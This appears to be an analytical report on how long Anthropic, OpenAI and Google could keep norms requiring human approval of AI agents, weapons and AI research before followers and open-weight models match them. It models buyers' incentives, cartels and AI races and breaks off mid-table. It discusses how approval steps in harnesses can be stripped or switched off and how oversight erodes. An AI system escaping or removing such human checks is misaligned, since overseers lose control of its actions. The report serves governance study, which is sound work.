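# How long leading AI developers can set norms for human control before followers and open-weight models catch up

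## The leading developers, their followers and norms for human control

A frontier developer is a company whose best artificial intelligence (AI) model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. In December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, clearly fit that description. They form an oligopoly, a market in which a few sellers are large enough that their joint choices set the terms. They could jointly adopt an autonomy norm, a shared rule on which actions an AI system may take without a human approving them or being able to stop them.

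Followers are companies that reach the same capabilities as the leaders later, and many of them publish their models for anyone to download. A follower, or somebody using a follower's model, can offer the same work with no human check, so customers who find the check slow or expensive can switch. How long the leaders can maintain a norm therefore depends on how long they stay ahead and how much of that time they spend agreeing on it.

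### Agents, harnesses and approval

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and memory and sets its permissions. When the model outputs a command to delete a file, the harness runs the command, blocks it, or holds it until a person has reviewed it.

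An engineer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a slow checkout page. The agent reads the shop's code, finds an inefficient database query, rewrites it and tests the new version on a copy of the site. None of this can harm customers, but the last step is to put the change on the live site, where a mistake could lose orders. An autonomy norm would require the harness to stop before that step, show the engineer the change and wait for her approval. Without the norm, the change goes live immediately. Approval may take two minutes if she is at her desk or all night if she is not, and a company with hundreds of agents would have to pay people to do little but approve changes. But the engineer occasionally catches a change that would have taken the shop offline.

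Developers often sell a model and a harness together. Anthropic's harness for programming is Claude Code, and Google's is Antigravity. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) scores coding agents as pairs of model and harness, and gives 59 points to Google's Gemini 4 Neon in Antigravity and 58 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code. But a model can easily be used with another company's harness. In *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, Liu (2026) reported for the state newspaper Global Times that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had announced in July that its V4-Flash model was fully adapted for Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. This matters for any norm that relies on an approval step in the harness, because whoever controls the harness can remove that step.

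### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to any input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), presented to a Harvard class on AI safety, defines open weights as trained weights that the developer releases for anyone to download and run. Open source is a stricter term that adds the training data and code. Very few well-known releases go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen, and none came with the account of its data that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference between open weights and open source hardly matters for autonomy norms, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, put it in a harness of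 their choice and train it further on their own data.

### The argument under test

The worry that competition will eliminate human control comes from work on gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the phrase for a loss of human influence that needs no sudden takeover by machines. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, the dependence weakens. Competition drives this process because firms that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind firms that hand real authority to AI systems, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". States that rely on people for defence or regulation would face the same pressure from other states.

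Kulveit and colleagues trace parts of this to earlier writers. Critch and Russell described in 2023 how companies might automate internally to move faster, then come to prefer dealing with other automated companies. Dafoe argued in 2015 that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes even where everyone is free, for a while, to make an uncompetitive choice. This report is about how long leading AI developers have that freedom.

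Applied to a market with a few leaders and many followers, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human oversight of an agent costs money and time.
2. A rival that drops the oversight can sell faster or cheaper work, and takes customers from sellers that keep it. A single developer therefore cannot keep strict oversight for long on its own.
3. A small group that sells all of the most capable agents could agree to keep it. Their customers would have no equally capable alternative.
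4. Followers outside the agreement reach the same capability some time later, and from then on the customers do have an alternative.
5. The agreement is therefore worth only as much as the group's lead over everyone else.

The first two steps restate the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and the rest adapts their point about remedies. Rules that limit AI's role tend to sacrifice some economic value, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. Such rules also work much less well if only some countries adopt them, because the strongest economies may then be those whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, though possibly useful ones on the way to a more robust solution.

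This forecast is reasoned from incentives, and it can fail in several ways. Dropping oversight brings no advantage if the mistakes of unsupervised agents cost buyers more than supervision does. In the shop, one lost day of orders could cost as much as many approvals. The group might also fail to agree, and then its lead would not help the norm. The conclusion is also too strong if something besides the lead, such as a law or an insurer's conditions, keeps buyers using supervised agents after an alternative appears.

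*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticizes the wider theory, pointing out that gradual scenarios, including the one in Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The narrower argument above doesn't seem to need that assumption. If progress at the frontier stalled while followers kept working, the followers would catch up and the leaders' agreement would lose its value sooner.

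### The market in December 2026

On 18 November the Artificial Analysis ranking, which combines several tests of reasoning, coding and office work, had Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third. The order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but rates it poor at software engineering. The order also changes quickly. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and within a month newer models from the same two companies had overtaken both.

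*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the models with published weights on 3 December. The best American model in this group was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier. The other Chinese models near the top were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

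| Developer | Country | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Neon | Closed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | Published |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Published |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Published |
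| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | Published |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | Published |

The table simplifies the market. OpenAI and Google also publish weights for the separate gpt-oss and Gemma models, while keeping their main GPT and Gemini lines closed. Many users already send their work to followers. Mozilla found that eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The count leaves out customers who buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it is a poor measure of shares of the whole market.

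### Three kinds of rival

A leading developer that keeps a human in charge can lose customers to three kinds of rival, and a norm constrains each kind differently.

If Google dropped the approval step while its peers Anthropic and OpenAI kept it, customers could switch to Google the same day with little or no loss of capability. The leading developers have hardly any technical lead over one another, so only their agreement protects the norm. But they are few and watch one another closely, so a breach in a public product would be hard to hide.

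**A follower selling a closed service** catches up later and runs the model on servers it controls. Moonshot was in that position for about two weeks, when it offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a service. Such a follower may not want to join the leaders' agreement, but it is still an identifiable company with customers and a government over it. It can join late, or a regulator can order it to restore the approval step, which would take effect for every customer at once.

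Anyone running downloaded weights picks the harness and decides whether it includes an approval step, so a promise by the developer does not bind them. They might be a bank with its own data centre, a hosting company that rents the model out, or a criminal group, and the developer may not know they exist.

Customers using the same model can be in more than one of these positions. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reported that Amazon sells Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, and also lets customers download it. Amazon could require human approval in the agents it hosts, but it has no comparable control over a copy on a customer's own machines. Amazon (2026) markets this as an advantage of Ergo, telling customers that open weights put them in control of their AI.

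### Why nobody can recall published weights

The developer of a closed model receives every request on its own servers, where staff can log it, refuse it, suspend the account or replace the model overnight. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses this control over downloaded copies. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot had placed the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Anyone who has downloaded the files has a complete working copy that needs no further contact with Moonshot. If Moonshot deleted the original page, those copies would still work, and any holder could upload them elsewhere.

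The developer of an open-weight model keeps a legal claim over its use, but often a weak one. Lambert describes licences for open weights as contracts. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell the model if they keep the licence notice. Other developers add conditions. The licence for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, requires a separate agreement from hosting businesses above $20 million in revenue, and the licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Google's terms for its early Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely, though Google moved Gemma 4 to a permissive licence. Courts have tested few of these conditions, and Lambert notes that those about branding have largely been ineffective. A developer must also find out who is breaking a condition before it can enforce it.

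Developers mainly influence an open-weight model before they release it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights. A developer could similarly train a model to stop and ask before taking risky actions, though this training might not survive once other people can modify the weights.

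Most people could not run a copy of Mistral Large 4 themselves, because its trillion parameters are far too many for an ordinary computer. They would reach it through a hosting company, which governments can pressure. Published weights also fall behind as the frontier advances, but they do not get worse. Each release raises the level of capability that people can use without any developer's supervision, and the developer cannot reliably lower it afterwards.

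### Two durations to compare

The argument compares two lengths of time. One is the window, which runs from when the leaders first have a capability to when a follower has an autonomous product with the same capability. The window can start before any public release because, as Raschka notes, developers may reach a given level earlier with private models. It ends only when the follower has a working agent, because buyers need more than a good set of weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* measures in months how far open models trail closed ones.

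The other is the time it takes to establish a norm. The leaders have to agree on wording, build the approval steps into their products and set up a way to detect defectors, meaning developers, hosts or users that could follow the norm but choose not to.

As a hypothetical example, suppose followers take ten months to match a new capability. If leaders take four months to establish a norm for human control, customers will have no equally capable alternative for the next six. If leaders take twelve months, a rival product will be on sale before the norm begins. Each new capability starts a new window, and a norm already in force may cover it without another negotiation. Leaders who stay ahead could then keep the norm on their newest agents for years, while unsupervised agents with last year's capabilities spread. How much that would achieve depends on what buyers need, and a shop that wants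 its checkout page fixed may not need the newest agent.

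## Stating the norm and the point at which a rival breaks it

Nobody can estimate how long the leaders could maintain a rule that says only "keep humans in control", because products with very different amounts of supervision would all satisfy it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the next two, the agent asks before significant steps, such as writing to a database, or only before critical ones, such as deleting the database. At the loosest, the agent never asks, though someone may audit its work later. A follower would break a rule set at the strictest level if its coding agent opened a file without asking, but could meet one set at the loosest by keeping a log.

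Three narrower norms are precise enough to work with:

1. The approval norm: a commercial agent takes no consequential action until a person has approved it.
2. The weapons norm: no weapon selects and attacks targets without a human.
3. The research norm: no AI system runs AI research without human oversight.

### The approval norm

The word "consequential" needs a definition. IMDA's examples include high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in medicine or law, and irreversible ones, such as payments, permanent deletions and sent messages. Developers already draw similar lines, though not in the same places. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks before actions with real-world consequences, makes the user watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines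 some high-risk tasks. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, reads files freely but by default asks before it edits one, runs a command or contacts a network. Because IMDA's list includes sent messages, an agent that answers two hundred customer emails a day would need two hundred approvals a day.

To break this norm, a rival needs an agent that does the customer's particular job well enough. The defector could be a follower, a hosting company that runs a follower's weights, or the customer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompting because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports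 are in both groups). We can't use these reports to estimate how common automatic approval is, because they cover only cases that somebody reported. But they do show that the norm needs a rule on whether customers may switch approvals off. Tencent lets users and organisations loosen the defaults project by project. If the leaders allow the same, their own customers can make the norm ineffective without going to a rival.

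Otherwise, one defector may be enough to break the norm if it publishes the weights of a good enough model. The norm then fails for every buyer who gains by switching to that model. The break point below shows which buyers those are.

### The weapons norm

A United Nations expert group has worked on the wording of this norm for years. Its *Rolling Text* (2025), written under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The definition includes systems for which a human set the target's parameters beforehand, so it would cover a drone sent to destroy any tank it finds in a valley.

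Small changes in wording determine whether many weapons are covered. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. On that reading, a drone with an autonomous attack mode would count even if its operators never used the mode. Turkey's delegate said that human judgement and control need not mean constant direct control in every phase of use. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

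A rival needs a sensor, software that recognises the target and a weapon that acts on the result, all reliable enough for battle. It probably doesn't need a frontier language model, so the lead that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold does little to protect this norm. Swissinfo reported that in the summer of 2026 the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had used such a weapon, though development was under way.

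States, arms makers and armed groups could all break the norm, and the ICRC warns that armed groups may acquire or modify weapons that states have developed. A single strong adversary could be enough to make the norm between states ineffective, because an army that expects to face machines that fire without waiting for a person has a reason to field its own, whatever other governments have promised. Halfway through the November 2026 review conference, Stop Killer Robots reported wide support for binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the final text lets either Russia or the United States veto binding rules under the convention.

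### The research norm

The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute calls the growing delegation of research work to AI systems "AI R&D automation". It reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, where no human needs to intervene. AI companies' agents already write code, run experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. These companies would therefore immediately breach a ban on all automated research. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development. One workable norm, based on the decisions that people still make, is that no developer may train a new model according to a plan that an AI system chose and no person reviewed.

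To threaten this norm, a rival needs research agents near the frontier and enough computing power to run them. A follower a year behind could also automate its research, but the leaders would have little reason to respond unless it began to catch up quickly. The leaders themselves are therefore the most likely to break the norm, and they would do so on their own premises, where outsiders can't see how much of the work a person reviewed.

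A single close rival can make this norm ineffective. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race if that risk is low, but if it is higher they can hold each other to a safe pace, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will race from then on. Secrecy weakens this threat, because a firm whose new capability stays hidden for a while before release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough, while at high levels it can survive any delay because neither firm wants to run the risk.

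### The break point

The break point comes when a buyer gains more from a follower's unsupervised agent than from a leader's supervised one. It applies most directly to the approval norm, where buyers choose between products. Let v be the value of a completed task, p the agent's success rate and k its price. Oversight costs h per task, in staff time and waiting, and catches a share c of failures before they do harm. Each uncaught failure costs the buyer d. L and F denote the leader and the follower.

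The leader's agent earns the buyer pL·v on average. From this the buyer pays the price and the cost of oversight. The agent fails with probability 1 − pL and the reviewer misses a share 1 − c of those failures, so the expected gain is

pL·v − kL − h − (1 − pL)(1 − c)d

The follower's agent has no reviewer. The buyer saves h, but every failure does its damage:

pF·v − kF − (1 − pF)d

Suppose, for illustration, that a completed task is worth 100. The leader's agent succeeds 80% of the time and costs 15, and the follower's succeeds 70% of the time and costs 6. Oversight costs 20 and catches 80% of failures. Let d be the buyer's loss from an uncaught failure. The leader's supervised agent is then worth 80 − 15 − 20 − 0.04d, or 45 − 0.04d, and the follower's unsupervised agent is worth 70 − 6 − 0.3d, or 64 − 0.3d. The two are equal when 0.26d = 19, or d is about 73. Buyers choose the follower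 if they would lose less than that from a failure, and the leader otherwise.

In general, the damage at which the buyer is indifferent is

d* = [h + (kL − kF) − (pL − pF)v] / [(1 − pF) − (1 − pL)(1 − c)]

The numerator is the buyer's net saving from switching, which is 20 on oversight plus 9 on the price, minus 10 in lost successes. The denominator is the increase in the chance of harm, from 4% of tasks to 30%.

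Each agent could also work the other way, the leader's without supervision and the follower's with it. The table gives the buyer's gain from all four arrangements:

| Agent | Supervised | Expected gain | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's | Yes | 45 − 0.04d | 43 | 41 | 37 |
| Leader's | No | 65 − 0.2d | 55 | 45 | 25 |
| Follower's | Yes | 44 − 0.06d | 41 | 38 | 32 |
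| Follower's | No | 64 − 0.3d | 49 | 34 | 4 |

With no norm, a buyer would run the leader's agent unsupervised if a failure costs less than 125, and would pay for supervision if it costs more. So in this example the norm adds supervision only for buyers whose failures cost between 73 and 125. Below 73, the norm does some harm, because buyers switch from an unsupervised agent that fails 20% of the time to one that fails 30% of the time.

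### Absolute thresholds and relative lag

The follower in the example is clearly worse than the leader but still takes part of the market. The success rate it needs to beat the leader's supervised agent depends on how much a failure costs the buyer. If a failure costs nothing, 51% is enough. If it costs 200, the follower needs 81%, and if it costs 1,000, the follower needs 92%, which is well above the leader's own rate.

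A follower's relative lag is its distance behind the leaders, in months or in test scores. An absolute threshold is the fixed level of capability that a job requires. Once both agents have mastered a job, the lag hardly matters for it. On an easier task of the same value, where the leader succeeds 98% of the time and the follower 96%, the break point rises from 73 to 750 with prices and oversight as before. The follower then wins every buyer except those for whom a mistake is very expensive. Followers could stay ten months behind for a decade, and the approval norm would still break for one kind of task after another as they crossed each threshold.

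The weapons norm depends almost entirely on an absolute threshold. The relative lag matters more for the research norm, because a developer automates its research mainly to get ahead of others or avoid falling behind. But the lag matters little until agents can do research without much help, which is also an absolute threshold.

With the original success rates, prices and oversight costs, the leader still wins at any level of damage once a completed task is worth more than 290, because its extra successes are then worth more than the reviewer costs. This may be why it is easiest to keep a person in charge of the newest and hardest work. But a firm that hands such work to an agent may need longer to check it, and then h would rise with v.

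### Who bears the damage

In the formula, d covers only what the buyer loses. Suppose an agent's failure leaks customer records and causes 200 in total damage, but the firm using the agent bears a quarter of it. Then d is 50, and the firm picks the follower's unsupervised agent, which gains it 49, compared with 43 from the leader's supervised agent. If the firm had to bear the full 200, it would pick the leader's agent, which would gain it 37, compared with 4 from the follower's, even though the follower's capability is the same. Making the firm bear about 37% of the damage would be enough to change its choice, and might have more effect than adding a year to the leaders' lead.

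Weapons are an extreme case because most of the harm from a mistaken attack falls on people who had no say in buying the weapon. An army may also care more about the seconds human approval takes than about the money it costs.

The leaders can also move the break point by changing the oversight. If they halve h to 10 by asking for fewer approvals, and still catch as many failures, the break point falls from 73 to about 35. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records that Microsoft has argued in a US government consultation for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. In the same consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start approving them without looking. If fatigue halves c to 0.4, the break point rises to about 106, and more buyers leave with good reason, because the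 check now misses most failures.

Firms can measure c, at least roughly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take, because very few rejections or very quick answers may mean that reviewers aren't really reading.

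The formula makes two simplifications that understate the value of supervision. It uses one figure for damage, but real failures range from trivial to ruinous, and a cautious buyer may pay extra to avoid the ruinous ones. It also treats a failure that the reviewer catches as a lost task, although the reviewer could often send the agent back to try again.

### Cartels and the firms outside them

The break point describes one buyer. Whether the leaders would keep to the norm among themselves is closer to a problem economists have studied in cartels, groups of sellers that agree to restrict competition. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) asked when a cartel remains stable if some sellers, called the competitive fringe, stay out of it.

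In the model, a fixed number of identical firms sell an identical product, and each extra unit costs more to make than the one before. Some of the firms form a cartel. The rest take the cartel's price as given and produce the quantity that is most profitable at that price. The cartel anticipates this and sets the price that maximizes its members' profit from the remaining customers.

To keep the price up, the members have to cut their output. Firms outside the group sell at the same high price without cutting theirs, so each earns more than a member does. d'Aspremont and colleagues quote the economist George Stigler's observation that a firm promoting a merger gets "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". If the leaders require approvals, a follower is in a similar position, because it can praise the norm while selling to customers who dislike it.

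It might seem that every member would leave, but a firm that leaves also weakens the cartel. Write πin(m) for a member's profit when the cartel has m members, and πout(m) for the profit of a firm outside it. No member wants to leave if

πout(m − 1) ≤ πin(m)

and no outsider wants to join if

πin(m + 1) ≤ πout(m)

d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that when the number of firms is finite, some size of cartel always meets both conditions. When the firms are infinitely many and infinitely small, none does, because no firm's exit has any effect on the price.

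The stable cartel may be too small to achieve much. In one example with simple demand and cost curves, only a cartel of three is stable, however many more firms the industry has. With nine firms, the three members raise the price by about 3%. Their profits rise by about 3%, and those of the six outsiders by about 6%. If all nine joined, the price would rise by a third, but each member would do better by leaving. It is a coincidence that there are also three leading AI developers, and the example is no basis for predicting how many of them would keep a norm.

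Each of three large developers would know that its own exit could end the agreement, which gives it some reason to stay. A small company hosting downloaded weights has no such reason, because it is close to the infinitely small firm in the model and would notice no difference whether it complied or not.

Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI, and some of these failures help the agreement hold while others weaken it. The leaders' agents are better than the followers', so customers have a reason to stay even if the terms are worse. Posada, who studied cartels whose members and rivals sell different products, found that the free-riding problem does not necessarily arise there. But the number of firms isn't fixed. Any company with enough chips can download weights and begin selling, so the fringe could take far more of the market than the model's outsiders, who are limited by rising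 costs. Followers also improve from year to year, which the model leaves out. Finally, the model only lets members join or leave, whereas a developer could stay in the agreement and quietly reduce its approval step to a formality.

An autonomy norm differs from a cartel most in what its members gain. A cartel's restriction raises the price, which pays its members directly. An approval step loses the leaders customers and brings them no benefit unless it prevents accidents they would have to pay for, or wins them trust or lighter regulation. If others bear most of the damage from accidents, the norm may well be harder to sustain than an ordinary cartel.

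### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

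Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. It also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 89% for nine. More teams make the race more dangerous because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks.

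When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows the winner 30% of full safety. Halving e raises that to 60%. In its simplest form, the argument about the leaders' window is that the size of the lead limits how cautious the leader can be, and that less enmity raises the limit.

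In this model, more information generally increases the risk. With two teams and the same values as before, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when capabilities become public. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. For μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

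People in a simplified race behaved in line with part of this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But this was a game, and a company also has to consider its lawyers and customers.

The model fits the research norm better than the approval norm. In the market for agents, no developer wins permanently, and one that finishes second can still sell its product. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but anyone who downloads a follower's weights can cause harm with them. Capabilities aren't independent draws, because followers learn from what the leaders release. It's also unclear how to count the teams when every user of an open-weight model decides how much to supervise it.

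Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similar result about the number of competitors in a model where labs divide their computing power between research and other uses. Two competing labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The risk of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. The 75% is an input from a published scenario, so only the direction of the change means much. Each of three labs counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, the same problem that arises when a buyer bears a quarter of the damage. If one lab slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the gain in safety is much smaller than under a common rule.

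Gan also found that complete openness would end the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, which restores part of the incentive to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

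## Measuring how far followers are behind

When Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, some analysts put it a few weeks behind the American leaders and others about six months behind. They used different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Readers need to know which test and rule produced an estimate before using it to judge how long the leaders have to set a norm.

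### Backward and forward lag

Backward lag is how long ago the leaders first reached the capability the follower has today. To measure it, an analyst scores the follower's best model and finds when the leaders first released a model that scored as well. Most published figures measure backward lag, because analysts can calculate it from past releases. Forward lag is how long the follower will take to reach the capability the leaders have today, so it requires a forecast.

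The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the leaders are G points ahead on some scale, and that they gain gL points a year while the follower gains gF. Then

backward lag = G / gL

forward lag = G / gF

If the leaders are 6 points ahead and gain 18 points a year while the follower gains 12, the leaders were at the follower's current level four months ago (the backward lag), and the follower will reach the leaders' current level in six months (the forward lag). When a follower improves faster than the leaders, its forward lag is shorter than its backward lag.

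The leaders' window for a new capability depends on the forward lag. The backward lag is a good substitute only while leaders and followers advance at roughly the same pace. Once a follower reaches an old frontier level, the forward lag for that level is known, and there are a few such cases.

### Matching models and fitting trend lines

Developers release models every few weeks or months, and a follower's score almost never equals a leader's exactly. One way to measure the lag is to find the leaders' models that scored just above and just below the follower's, and count the time from each one's release to the follower's release. The lower-scoring model came out earlier, so it gives a longer lag than the higher-scoring one.

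Another method is to fit a line through each side's best scores over time and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This averages out lucky and unlucky releases and shows whether the distance is growing. But the result depends on the shape of line the analyst chooses, and a line fitted to three years of slow progress will hide a real jump in the latest model.

### Putting different tests on one scale

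Both methods need a single score for each model. That is awkward, because few models take all the same tests, and a test that separated models well in 2024 may now give all of them nearly full marks. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, handles both problems. In its simplest form, a model has a capability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

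p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. If its capability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if one unit lower, 27%. The analyst starts from a table of which models solved which tasks and finds the capabilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit the table. Two models that never took the same test can still get scores on the same scale if other models took both tests.

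The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, uses this one-parameter version, scaled so that each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. In CAISI (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

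Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. It gives each benchmark a difficulty δ and a slope α, and a model with capability θ has an expected score of σ(α(θ − δ)). A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar capability well.

The widely quoted Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a simpler measure, an average of benchmark scores with weights that people chose. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) objects that 58% of the weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, and that the index ignores how hard each benchmark is. The analyst still thinks it ranks models well by everyday usefulness.

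All these scales reduce an AI model to one number. Under the one-parameter model, an AI model that is better than another at one task must be better at every task, but this is often false of real AI models.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Using results from Epoch and from Moonshot, scaling01 calculated an ECI score of 155.5 for it, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On that scale, its closest neighbours among the American frontier models were two from OpenAI:

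- GPT-5.3 Codex, just below it, came out on 5 February, 161 days or 5.3 months earlier.
- GPT-5.4 Pro, just above it, came out on 5 March, 133 days or 4.4 months earlier.

Comparing adjacent models therefore gave a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The fitted trend lines gave 6.1 months, so K3 may have been better than the usual Chinese release.

To estimate the forward lag, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April. Epoch had no score for Mythos Preview, so he converted Anthropic's own figure and got 161, with an interval from 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch. The 90% band runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months, and it would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the score of 161. Moonshot and Z.ai were each improving faster than the Chinese frontier as a whole, and their trend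 lines reach 161 in a little under nine months.

Using the same index, the same analyst found a lag of about five months looking back and 11 months looking forward. The backward-looking figure came from models with scores close to K3's, so Mythos Preview, which scored far higher, had no effect on it. A leader can therefore jump far ahead without changing that figure, and the jump shows up only later, when followers take longer than usual to reach the leader's score.

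Forecasts of the forward lag have a poor record. Fortune (2026) reported that when K3 arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months. The 11-month forecast may also prove too long. According to scaling01, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, had an ECI score of 160, almost the same as Mythos Preview. In Raschka's comparison, which uses a different scale, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was above Fable 5 when its weights came out on 4 November. That was 148 days after Fable 5's release and four months before the Chinese trend line was due to reach Mythos Preview.

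This is an imperfect test of the forecast, because the measured lag depends on the scale. K3's lag was about two months shorter on Raschka's scale than on the ECI, counting from the release of its weights. But those two months would account for only half of the difference.

### When the clock starts and stops

Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the launch, though scaling01 warns that they may have had a different version. A measure of how long Anthropic had the capability to itself should therefore start in February, while a measure of how long customers had no alternative should start when they could buy something similar, probably at the release of Fable 5.

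| Start of the clock | Date in 2026 | Months until the Chinese trend line reaches 161 |
|---|---|---|
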